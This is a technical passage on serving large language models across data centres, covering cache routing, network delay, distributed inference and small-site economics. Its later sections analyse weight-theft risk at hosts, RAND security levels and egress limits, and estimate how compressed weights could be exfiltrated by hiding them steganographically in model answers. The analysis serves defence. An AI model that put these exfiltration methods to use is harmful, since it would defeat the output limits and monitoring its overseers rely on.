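Assigning each session to one machine loads the machines unevenly. Sessions vary in length and activity, so some machines become overloaded while others sit idle. OpenAI keeps its caches on individual machines, and according to its guide, traffic above 15 requests a minute can overflow to other machines, which may not have the cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang that accounts for how evenly the caches are spread, so that one machine doesn't end up with too many sessions. AMD's router drops a session's assignment once the session has gone idle.

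For long sessions, uneven load usually costs less than cache misses. Suppose keeping sessions in place lowers a fleet's average utilisation from 80% to 70%. Every token then costs 14% more, and the fifty-turn session costs 2.3 cents instead of 2.0. If one later turn in ten missed the cache instead, the session would cost 6.0 cents. Keeping the session in place is worthwhile if it prevents a miss on even one later turn in 140. A one-off question has no earlier cache to reuse, so the lab can send it to whichever host has room.

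Cache-aware routing is more flexible. The router keeps an index of which machines hold which blocks, and sends each request to the machine with the lowest

cost = a × tokens to recompute + b × work already waiting

The operator chooses the weights a and b. Setting a to zero gives ordinary load balancing, and setting b to zero sends every request to the machine with the best match, however long its queue.

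Suppose an agent sends 102,000 tokens, of which 100,000 are cached on a server with a three-second queue. Another server is idle but has nothing cached. If each server has eight H200s and processes 56,000 input tokens a second, the idle server finishes prefill in 1.8 seconds and the busy one in slightly over three. CoreWeave's *Why Agentic Inference Needs Prefix-Aware Routing Infrastructure* also says, without giving measurements, that waiting for a busy machine can take longer than recomputing. But the idle server has to process 51 times as many tokens as the busy one would. If many sessions move to get faster answers, the extra prefill soon uses up the idle machines' capacity.

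Quilici and colleagues report that, in a test on eight H200s, using settings meant for agents raised the output of Nvidia's router by 8% over its default settings and cut the 95th-percentile wait for the first token by 43%. The router itself needs more computing power as active sessions grow in number and length. Processing its lookups in batches raised median output by 22% when there were 512 sessions.

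A third option is a shared store, in which machines save their caches to a common pool of memory and disks. vLLM supports such a pool, and any copy of the model can load a cache from it, so it matters less which machine receives a request. With the four helper agents, one machine would process the common instructions and the other three would load the results. Loading speed still matters. AMD reports that combining a shared pool with loading caches before the engine needed them made the slowest first tokens arrive up to 3.2 times faster and raised throughput by 7.7%, even though the hit rate hardly changed.

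Moving caches between chips can also introduce errors. In one SGLang setup, the prefill and decode chips divided the cache differently, and pieces of it ended up in the wrong places. When engineers tested whether the model could find facts hidden in a shared text of 127,500 tokens, it got 2 out of 128 right before a fix and all 128 afterward. A speed test would have missed the fault, because the wrong answers arrived as quickly as correct ones.

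These pools work best inside one data centre, where the links are fast. Sharing a pool between hosts would mean sending gigabytes over long distances whenever a session moved, so a lab with several hosts would probably keep each session on one host and use cache-aware routing and a shared store inside each site.

### The price of cached text and its cost

Customers see cache reuse mainly as a discount. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much it saves on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used an agent that answered research questions by searching the web. Its instructions were 10,000 tokens long, and they ran 40 sessions for each model and setting. To prevent caching, they put a random identifier at the start of the instructions. In other settings, they placed identifiers later, so the services could reuse only the text before them.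 The table shows the results for the setting they judged best for each model.

| Model | Lower price | Shorter wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% | 6.1% |

Lumer and colleagues conclude that caching only the instructions gives the most consistent benefits. With GPT-4o, caching the whole history made the first token arrive 8.8% later than with no caching. But caching only the instructions suits sessions in which they make up much of the input. In the fifty-turn session, reusing only the first 20,000 tokens would leave 2.47 million to process, 21 times as many as in the best case. OpenAI's advice to keep the growing history reusable fits long coding sessions better.

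The savings are based on list prices and the token counts each service reported, so they don't show what the companies themselves saved. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read cached text on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. These differences probably reflect pricing decisions as well as costs. Customers pay 25% more than the normal input price to write text to the cache for five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour.

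At Fable 5.2's prices, the input for the fifty-turn session would cost a customer $1.85 with full reuse, including $1.18 for writing 118,000 tokens to the cache and $0.67 for reading 3.33 million from it. Without caching, it would cost $27.60. If one in ten later turns missed the cache and Anthropic charged for writing their input again, it would cost $5.11.

According to OpenAI's guide, the minimum cache lifetime determines whether text qualifies for the cached price, but doesn't guarantee that the machines reuse stored results. OpenAI can apparently charge the cached price for text it has to process again. A lab that bills this way bears the cost of misses caused by its own routing. If it moves sessions between hosts too freely, its machine costs can triple while its customers' bills stay the same.

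## Distance, delay and hardware scattered over many sites

A lab can keep each session at one site so that it can reuse cached data, but the site with idle machines may be far from the user. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message takes at least 25 milliseconds to cover 5,000 kilometres. How much this slows an answer depends on what data must travel that distance and how often.

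A lab can put a whole copy of the model at each site, spread the layers of one copy over several sites, or run prefill at one site and decode at another. The table shows the delay that distance adds to a request with 100,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. It assumes links that take 20 milliseconds each way and carry 10 gigabits per second, and a KV cache of 50 kilobytes per token.

| Arrangement | What travels between sites | Added delay |
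|---|---|---|
| Whole copy at each site | The text, once | 0.04 seconds |
| Layers of one copy spread over sites, with four links | Intermediate results, for every token | about 36 seconds |
| Prefill at one site, decode at another | The KV cache, once | about 4 seconds |

### A whole copy at each site

When one site holds the whole model, only text has to travel to and from it. An input of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, while its KV cache would be 5 gigabytes. The answer starts one round trip later than it would from a nearby machine, and then the tokens arrive at the usual pace. At 38 tokens per second, an answer of 444 tokens takes about 12 seconds, so a round trip of 40 milliseconds makes almost no difference. A coding agent needs a round trip at every turn, but over fifty turns that adds only two seconds.

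Queues can delay a response more than distance does. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) measured how long Amazon's Bedrock took to return the first token from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. They sent requests of fewer than ten tokens from seven cloud regions to six, for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected more than 900,000 samples. The median wait mostly increased with distance. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait was shortest when the request went to another continent.

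The median wait in London also rose during the local daytime. The time to open a network connection stayed steady, so busy machines probably caused the long waits. Martin and Dogar could not see inside Bedrock to confirm this, and a small, older model may not have the same queues as a leading one.

Sending requests to distant sites also takes little extra computing. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) cites a Google demonstration that routed requests across American and European clusters with less than 1% overhead. So if a lab has already committed to pay for machines on another continent, distance is rarely a good reason to leave them idle.

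A distant site may be faster than a nearby one if it already holds the cache for a request's text. *KVCompass* (2026) describes a system, tested on three continents, that finds cached text in other regions and sends requests there. Recomputing 100,000 tokens on eight of the example's H200s would take 1.8 seconds, many times longer than a round trip across an ocean.

### One copy with its layers spread over several sites

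A lab can also give each site some of the model's layers. The first site processes a token and sends the result to the next, and so on to the last layer. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, model the delay in roughly this form:

time per output token = Σ (link delay + layers at the site × time per layer)

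When a model is split across a chain of sites, each token has to cross every link, and the model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. Four links of 20 milliseconds each add 80 milliseconds per token, so one user would receive at most 12.5 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast chips.

Serving more users at once doesn't remove the cost, because slow requests hold their cache memory for longer. The 16 H200s in the example have enough memory for about 515 requests of 32,000 tokens at a time. If each request receives at most 12.5 tokens per second, the chips together produce at most 6,400 tokens per second, compared with 19,500 at one site. A million output tokens would then cost at least $2.07 instead of $0.68.

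Speculative decoding raises the speed limit because the large model checks several guessed tokens on each trip through the chain. If a trip yields three tokens on average, one user can get up to 37.5 tokens per second. But the same technique would also speed up a copy at a single site.

Splitting individual layers across sites would be much worse, because the sites would have to exchange results within every layer. At 20 milliseconds each, 61 exchanges would take 1.2 seconds per token. The same problem arises if a lab puts a layer's experts at different sites. The wide installations that make a trillion-parameter model cheap to serve therefore have to stay within one building or a group of buildings very close together.

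#### Petals

Petals, a system for pooling volunteers' GPUs, showed that a large model could run this way over the ordinary Internet. *Petals* (2022) calculated that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, needed 44 consumer GPUs with 8 gigabytes each, or 22 with its weights stored in 8 bits. Using fewer machines also reduced the number of network links each token had to cross.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, measured how fast BLOOM produced text in several settings. The table gives their results for 128-token sequences.

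| Machines | Network | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 3 A100s in one server | Fast links inside the server | 2.46 |
| 3 A100s as separate servers | 1 gigabit per second, round trip under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 3 A100s as separate servers | 100 megabits per second, round trip 100 ms | 1.23 |
| 10 RTX 3090s, with 10 users | 100 megabits per second, round trip 100 ms | 0.34 |
| 14 mixed servers in Europe and North America | The Internet | 0.83 |
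| 1 A100, loading layers from ordinary memory | None | 0.05 |

Delay mattered much more than bandwidth. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth slowed the three A100s by only 3%, because servers pass each other only a few kilobytes per token. Raising the round trip from under 5 to 100 milliseconds then added about 210 milliseconds per token. That is close to the time taken by four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, with one from the user to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the user.

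Volunteers in Petals may also switch off their machines, which erases the KV cache for the layers those machines held. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each part of the chain, so a replacement server can rebuild the lost cache while the other servers keep theirs. In a test on a smaller model with sequences of 1,024 tokens, Petals produced 7.8 tokens per second when one in a thousand messages between servers failed, while a system that started again after each failure produced 0.5. When one message in a hundred failed, Petals slowed to 2.2 tokens per second and the other system did not finish within an hour.

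#### Where to put the layers

Sun and colleagues improved on Petals by changing how many layers each server holds. They ran BLOOM on nine virtual servers made from three A100s, with simulated 100-millisecond round trips between distant clusters. Petals took 4.6 to 6.3 seconds per token on average, including the wait for the first token, and their method took 1.0 to 2.0 seconds.

Most of the improvement came from leaving more memory free. Petals filled each large server with 53 of BLOOM's 70 layers, so there was often no room for a new request's cache and the request had to wait. Sun and colleagues' method first decides how many simultaneous requests to support, and sets

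layers on a server = memory ÷ (size of a layer + requests × cache per layer)

rounded down. It then assigns layers to the fastest servers first, counting both their chips and their network delay, and sends each request along the quickest chain. Each large server ended up with 41 layers. Finding the best possible arrangement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of servers grows, so the method settles for a good one.

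Even the improved system is far too slow for a commercial chatbot. It uses an old model and mostly small slices of GPUs, so newer hardware would do better, but it would not reduce the network delay between sites. Some researchers suggest splitting a model's layers among hosts for security, so that no host holds the whole model. A lab that did this would face the same delays.

#### Moving only the guesses

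Martin and Dogar propose a less demanding use for distant GPUs. Their system, WANSpec, uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses tokens and a large model checks them. It moves the draft model to a site with spare GPUs and leaves the large model where it is. The distant draft model keeps guessing while the large model checks earlier guesses, which hides some of the network delay. When a guess is wrong, corrected ones take a full round trip to arrive, so the large model's site runs its own copy of the draft model in the meantime.

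In a test between two Amazon regions on the American east coast, WANSpec moved more than half of the drafting work away from the main site, and answers arrived slightly sooner. Between the east and west coasts, where a round trip took about 70 milliseconds, the benefit shrank and some answers took longer. In simulations, the method was useful only for round trips of up to about 20 to 30 milliseconds, which is too short for a lab to borrow GPUs from a continent where it is night.

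The large model in the cloud test had 8 billion parameters and the draft model had 1 billion. With a trillion-parameter model, drafting would be a much smaller share of the work, so moving it would free few of the expensive chips. Martin and Dogar also left batching for later work, though a lab would need it to serve many users cheaply.

### Prefill in a separate data centre

Running prefill and decode at different sites lets a lab use the best chip for each stage without having both chips in one building. The two sites exchange data only once per request, but they have to move the whole KV cache:

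transfer time = bytes per token × context length ÷ bandwidth

At 50 kilobytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 5 gigabytes, or 40 gigabits. Sending it takes 4 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 0.4 seconds at 100. The prefill site can send each layer's results while it works on the next, but this helps only if the link can carry the cache as fast as the site produces it. Eight of the example's H200s process 56,000 input tokens per second and would produce about 22 gigabits of cache per second. On a link slower than that, recomputing the cache at the other site would be quicker, if machines there were available.

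*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast several open models produce cache during prefill, each running on eight H200s. For inputs of about 32,000 tokens, MiniMax M2.5 produced 60 gigabits of cache per second, while Ring-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters, produced 2.6. A prefill site with 512 H200s would need a connection of about 3,800 gigabits per second for MiniMax and about 170 for Ring.

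Ring needs so much less because it is a hybrid model, in which most layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and only a few have a cache that grows with it. Ring also compresses those caches.

The researchers then worked out the effect on an internal hybrid model, which also has a trillion parameters. Its cache for about 128,000 tokens is 2.4 gigabytes, a third of what the example model would need. They compared 96 H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, with a system with 64 H20s at one site and 32 H200s for prefill at another, joined by a link of about 100 gigabits per second. Inputs averaged 27,000 tokens.

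| System | Requests per second | 90th-percentile wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s at one site | 2.11 | 9.7 seconds |
| All prefill on the distant H200s | 2.45 | 3.5 seconds |
| Only long prefill on the distant H200s | 3.24 | 3.5 seconds |

The best system sent an input to the H200s only if it had more than about 19,400 uncached tokens. About half of all requests met this condition, and sending their caches used an average of 13 gigabits per second of the link. Shorter inputs stayed on the H20s because they made poor use of the H200s and produced more cache data per second of computing.

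Output rose by 54%, but the gain for the same money was about 15% because H200s cost more than H20s. The results for the whole system come from a formula, based on the model's speed and cache sizes measured on real chips. Sudden bursts of long requests could slow the real link, although 87% of its capacity is free.

Coding agents would gain less from remote prefill, which is better suited to long documents that users send for the first time. In the fifty-turn session, the first request has 20,000 new tokens and would barely qualify for the distant site. Each later request adds only 2,000 and would stay local unless its cache had been lost.

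Labs with older model designs can shrink the cache before sending it. *SmartGen* (2026) transfers only the entries that the model is likely to use, and describes an earlier system, HACK, that stores each number in 2 bits. Going from 16 bits to 2 would cut the 4-second transfer to half a second, but the lab would have to check that answers stayed as good. None of these methods reduces the number of places that hold the weights, since the prefill site needs a full copy too.

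### Small sites and idle machines

Several companies want to serve models at small sites with spare electricity or on computers that people already own. The table applies their proposals to the example model. It assumes 64 H200s at the small power site, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a car with 64 gigabytes.

| Host | Does the example model fit? | Requests of 32,000 tokens at once | Who pays for power | What interrupts it |
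|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site with spare power | Yes | about 3,560 | The site's operator | Sunset, or limits on the grid |
| SPAN's box at a home | Yes | about 190 | SPAN, apart from a flat fee | High demand in the house, repairs |
| Gaming computer | No; the weights alone need 42 | None | The owner | The owner starts to use it |
| Parked car | No; the weights alone need 16 | None | The owner | Someone drives away |

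#### Sites with spare power

Proposed sites for the hardware range from solar plants to farms. Solar plants can waste up to 20% of their electricity, and the American start-up Rune wants to run GPUs on the wasted power, according to *RELIC use direct current from solar panels without conventional conversion* (Udinmwen, 2026). *This British farm is running AI on pig muck* (Hale, 2026) describes small data centres powered by slurry. *Distributed inference turns stranded power into AI compute* (Anthony, 2026) quotes a Dell executive who says that customers want software to link as many as 1,000 small sites.

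A frontier model could run well at many such sites. An installation of 64 H200s, about the size beyond which adding chips saves little, draws only 96 kilowatts. Each site would hold a whole copy of the model, so the distance between sites would add little delay. A thousand of these installations would draw about as much power as one 100-megawatt data centre, but the lab would have to store its weights at a thousand sites.

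Cheap electricity is a weak reason to build scattered sites, because power is only about 4% of the example's cost. A site that ran only six hours a day, on surplus solar power, would have the same chip costs as one running all day but produce a quarter of the tokens. Even with free electricity, its cost per million tokens would rise from $0.67 to about $2.56. The site therefore needs batteries, a grid connection or another steady source, such as gas from slurry.

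Hale reports that farms could earn ten times as much from AI as from selling electricity to the grid. That is plausible, since the chips in the example rent for 25 times the cost of their electricity. But most of that money has to pay for the chips, so the farmer would keep it only if he bought them himself.

The best argument for small sites is that they can open sooner, and chips bring in no revenue until a site opens. Rune says it can deliver working GPUs in 42 days, while Scientific American reports that upgrading a substation for a 100-megawatt data centre takes four to seven years in most of the United States.

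However, small sites don't always get power quickly. Lorica considers replacing a one-gigawatt campus with forty sites of 25 megawatts each. In one simulation, two sites in San Francisco with a combined demand of 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. In another, a 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Half of 55 pricing plans from American utilities set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or less.

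#### Boxes on the sides of houses

SPAN's plan to put 16 GPUs at each home avoids some of these delays because the houses already have grid connections. According to the company, a newer house typically has a 200-ampere supply and uses about 80 amperes at its peak. Even with a safety margin, that leaves another 80 amperes for computing. The household pays a flat fee for power and Wi-Fi but nothing for the box. A backup battery covers short periods when the house needs more electricity, and SPAN can delay work or move it to other homes.

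Filling that spare capacity causes problems for the grid. Rich Brown, a former energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, told Scientific American that utilities rely on households using power at different times. Boxes that run all day would remove the quiet periods and might create new peaks in demand. Jonathan Koomey, who studies data centres' energy use, doubts that the benefits will outweigh the economies of scale of a large building. He also notes that households will need more of their own supply as they switch to electric cars and heating.

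Only about 190 long requests would fit in a box alongside the example model, so each read of its weights would serve fewer users. At full power and $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, a box uses about $1,500 of electricity a month, and SPAN would pay most of that. Repairs would also cost more, because matching a 100-megawatt data centre would take about 8,000 homes and a technician would have to visit each one separately. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is convinced the technology can work but thinks SPAN may be underestimating these costs.

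#### "Airbnb for inference"

Other companies buy no hardware and instead pay people to run AI models on their idle computers. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two such start-ups, Far Labs and Evolving Edge. An older company, Salad, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* gives an estimate of three billion idle GPUs worldwide, which helps explain the interest in using them.

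The start-ups are sensibly aiming at smaller open models. FAR Labs can split a model over several machines, but the example model would need at least 42 gaming cards. If each link took 20 milliseconds, network delay would add 0.84 seconds to each token. On its website, FAR Labs also promises owners that its work stops as soon as they use their computers. If each computer had a 1% chance of dropping out in a ten-minute period, a chain of 42 would lose at least one machine in about a third of those periods.

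Owners pay for the electricity and receive money for the tokens they process. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that earnings on one network, Darkbloom, had fallen to $1.23 a day. A large gaming card that draws 450 watts uses about $1.84 of electricity a day at $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, so with those earnings its owner would lose money by running it all day. Macs use much less power than gaming computers, so their owners may still make a little money.

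#### Parked cars

In October 2025, Elon Musk suggested that Tesla's parked cars could do the same work. He imagined 100 million cars with a kilowatt of computing power each, or 100 gigawatts in all. Their owners would already have paid for the chips, cooling and large battery in each car.

A chip built for driving has to run a fairly small model quickly, so it doesn't need the memory of a data-centre GPU. Even with 64 gigabytes per car, 16 cars could hold the example's weights but almost no caches. The cars would also have to communicate over Wi-Fi or mobile networks. A car drawing a kilowatt for ten hours would use 10 kilowatt-hours, about a seventh of a typical electric car's battery, so it would need to be plugged in. Many cars would leave at the same time each morning, just as office workers began to send requests.

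#### Small models and work that can wait

These machines are much more useful when each one can hold a whole model. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card with some room for caches. Each request then needs only one computer and one round trip, and if the owner returns to use that computer, another can restart the request. For live translation or a voice assistant, a nearby machine can also answer sooner than a distant data centre.

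Jobs with no one waiting, such as sorting a large archive overnight, suit sites with irregular power because the operator can pause them when the grid is short of electricity. California's grid operator has proposed faster connections for customers who agree to such pauses, according to Lorica, so flexible work could help a site open sooner. Chips too old to rent out would suit this work best, because leaving them idle costs little.

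Splitting a large model among volunteers is harder to justify for large batch jobs that can wait. When Borzunov and colleagues had BLOOM read large batches of text instead of writing answers, 14 servers in Europe and North America processed 179 tokens per second. A single A100, a data-centre GPU, processed 152 while loading the layers one after another from ordinary memory, because it could use each layer on thousands of tokens before loading the next.

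## How weights can be taken from a rented machine

A site needs a full copy of the weights to serve a frontier model well, so each site a lab adds is another place they can be stolen from. A thief needs only one copy, and the example model's one terabyte of weights fits on a thumb-sized drive.

### From the lab's store to the accelerator

The lab keeps an encrypted master copy of the weights in its own storage. To open a new site, it sends a copy over the network to the host's disks. When the service starts, software on the rented machines requests a decryption key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, where they stay in plaintext.

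| Point of exposure | Who could use it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the site | Someone tapping the line, most likely a state | The traffic and the key that protects it |
| Disk copies and backups | Storage staff, intruders | The file and its key |
| Decryption keys | Lab or host staff, or someone using their accounts | Permission to request a key, or a flaw in the key service |
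| Running servers | The host's administrators | Control of the software beneath the lab's |
| Shared machines | Other tenants | A flaw in the barrier between customers |
| Management software | Criminal groups, states | A flaw or a stolen login |
| The building | Technicians, burglars | Time alone with a machine, and often special equipment |
| Retired hardware | Recyclers, the next tenant | Disks that nobody wiped, and any key |

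Encryption makes the early stages fairly safe, because someone who copies a disk gets a terabyte of useless data unless they also have the key. But a key is typically only 32 bytes long, so it can leak through a channel far too slow to carry the weights. In a May 2025 security report, Anthropic described a rule meant to prevent anyone from getting the weights with just one stolen account. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. In a managed model service, the host's approval rules matter at least as much as the lab's.

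The host's administrators may be able to read a virtual machine's memory from outside. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) treats a rogue administrator and a dishonest cloud company as separate threats. A rogue administrator has to hide the theft from colleagues and keep it out of the company's logs, while a company copying a model would control those logs. Chrapek and colleagues worry less about cloud companies stealing models than about them breaking contracts, for example by secretly altering a model to save money.

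People disagree about whether a large host would steal a customer's weights. Oliver Habryka argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. In the comments, he guesses a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic replied that stealing weights would be a serious crime and that the company would lose more than it could gain.

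Habryka also estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people, including staff at hosts, have or could request access to systems that process Anthropic's weights. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights themselves. Both could be right, since a technician may have physical access to a machine without permission to read its memory.

Other tenants are a threat mainly where customers share machines. In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, showed that a specially made model file could escape its isolated environment on Hugging Face, a site that hosts and runs AI models, and potentially reach other customers' models. They found a similar weakness at Replicate, which also runs models for customers, and both companies fixed the flaws. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers (packaged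 programs) on GPUs. A malicious container could take over the server it ran on and access the data and models of any other customer there.

A lab that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, but it still depends on the software that the host uses to start, update and repair machines. This software is an attractive target because one flaw may give an attacker access to machines in many data centres. Attackers with large budgets collect flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and RAND advises defenders to assume that capable attackers have several at any time.

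Someone with physical access to a machine can bypass its network defences. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, so someone who unplugs a server and carries it away gets only what is on its disks. Reading the weights from a running machine takes more skill and equipment than stealing it.

Disks keep their data after hardware wears out or a lab leaves a host. If the lab controls the encryption keys, it can make the old copies unreadable by deleting the keys. This doesn't help if someone at the host has already copied a key or the unencrypted data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes "access persistence" among the risks of letting outside evaluators examine a model. Host staff pose the same risk if their logins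 still work after a contract ends.

### Why more sites mean more risk

If each of n sites has a chance p of losing the weights in a year, and the sites are independent, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Hosts don't publish figures for p. The table assumes 1%.

| Sites | Chance of a theft in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% |
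| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 26% is probably too high, because the sites are unlikely to be independent. Many hosts use the same operating systems and Nvidia software, so an attacker who has one previously unknown flaw could use it at all of them. In the extreme case, where a single shared flaw is the only way into any of the 30 sites, the yearly chance of a theft would remain 1%, but the attacker could break into all 30 at once.

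Treating every site as equally safe probably makes the estimate too low. A lab that starts with the best-defended hosts will add weaker ones as it expands. If three sites each have a 1% chance of theft in a year and 27 each have a 3% chance, the chance of at least one theft rises to 57%, again assuming thefts are independent. A thief can also look for the weakest site instead of choosing one at random.

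The risk of theft also depends on the country the machine is in. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations on their own soil. A lab that runs its model in several countries may face that problem in some of them even if it doesn't at home.

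### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gives labs and their critics a common scale for comparing defences. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods. The experts rated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, and RAND set out a security level (SL) to match each class.

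| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, sweeps of the premises for devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, enclaves, four independent layers of security |
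| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation for weights outside production, eight layers |

Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A lab that prepares only for criminals could therefore leave those eight open. Strong defenses against one kind of attack also don't make up for weak defenses against another, since even excellent software won't stop a bribed technician.

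The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out more detailed requirements for that level.

RAND didn't grade individual labs, and outsiders can see little of their defences. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company. That is close to SL3, which also covers insiders. RAND's scale applies to the whole system, so if a lab meets SL4 in its own buildings and one of its hosts meets only SL2, an attacker can attack the host instead.

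### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a set of machines in a given time. It takes advantage of the weights' size, which is a nuisance for a thief:

time to take the weights = size in bits ÷ bits allowed out per second

A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours to send out at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that limiting outgoing data works however the thief broke in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way.

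RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits were very useful and would hardly affect users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and hoped to lower them until a thief would struggle to finish taking the weights before being noticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a physical limit on the connection that holds even if an attack goes undetected.

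#### A smaller file to steal

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Companies that compress a model to run it cheaply need it to stay fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression.

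At 1.15 bits per parameter, the example model would shrink from a terabyte to 144 gigabytes and could be copied out in 13 days under a limit of 1 megabit per second. A real model of that size might lose more quality. When Brown and colleagues reduced a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they retrained it only a twentieth as much. They also suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how far its weights changed, not its abilities.

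#### Answers have to leave

A lab can't reduce the limit to zero, because users need their answers. At 4 bytes per token, one copy of the example model sends out 0.64 megabits per second when it produces 20,000 tokens per second. A larger site has to send out more, while the weights stay the same size.

| Copies at the site | Lowest limit that lets all answers out | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 144 gigabytes |
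|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 megabits per second | 145 days | 21 days |
| 100 | 64 megabits per second | 35 hours | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 640 megabits per second | 3.5 hours | 30 minutes |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance, which would cut off every user and soon attract attention. A careful thief would hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

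days = (size of the weights × compression ratio) ÷ (data per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

In one hypothetical attack, the attacker controls the servers but can't enter the building, and receives the model's answers through 200,000 fake accounts. Stolen weights make up a tenth of the data in each answer. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and the attacker compresses it to a thirty-second of its size. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, compression shortens the theft from 16 years to 188 days. If each account also receives one picture a day, compression shortens it from 118 days to less than four. A lab that wants a low limit on the data leaving its servers should therefore produce pictures, sound and video on separate machines that don't hold the main model's weights.

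How much text has to leave the site also depends on the kind of work. Coding agents send a model far more text than they get back, and the answer to a median AgentX request is less than 2 kilobytes. Labs can also keep a model's private reasoning inside the site, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an influential 2024 argument for these limits, suggested that a top model's total output might be about as large as its weights, and probably no more than a few orders of magnitude larger. In February 2025, DeepSeek's services produced 168 billion output tokens a day. That is about 670 gigabytes of text, roughly the size of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each. At that rate, a year's output would be hundreds of times the size of the weights, so a simple cap on plain text would not stop a thief willing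 to take the weights out slowly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes compressing the answers as well. A weaker model, whose theft the lab can accept, runs both inside and outside the protected area. It predicts what the strong model will write, and the site sends out only the information needed to correct those predictions. In an optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token. DeepSeek's daily output would then come to about 2 gigabytes, and a thief who used that whole allowance would need most of a year to take V3's uncompressed weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the strongest models only answer a weaker model's questions, in very few bits, while the weaker model writes the text for the user.

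Redwood Research estimated a 25% chance that limits could cheaply stop all theft over the network, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence. The author had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea and was not a security expert.

#### Checking the answers

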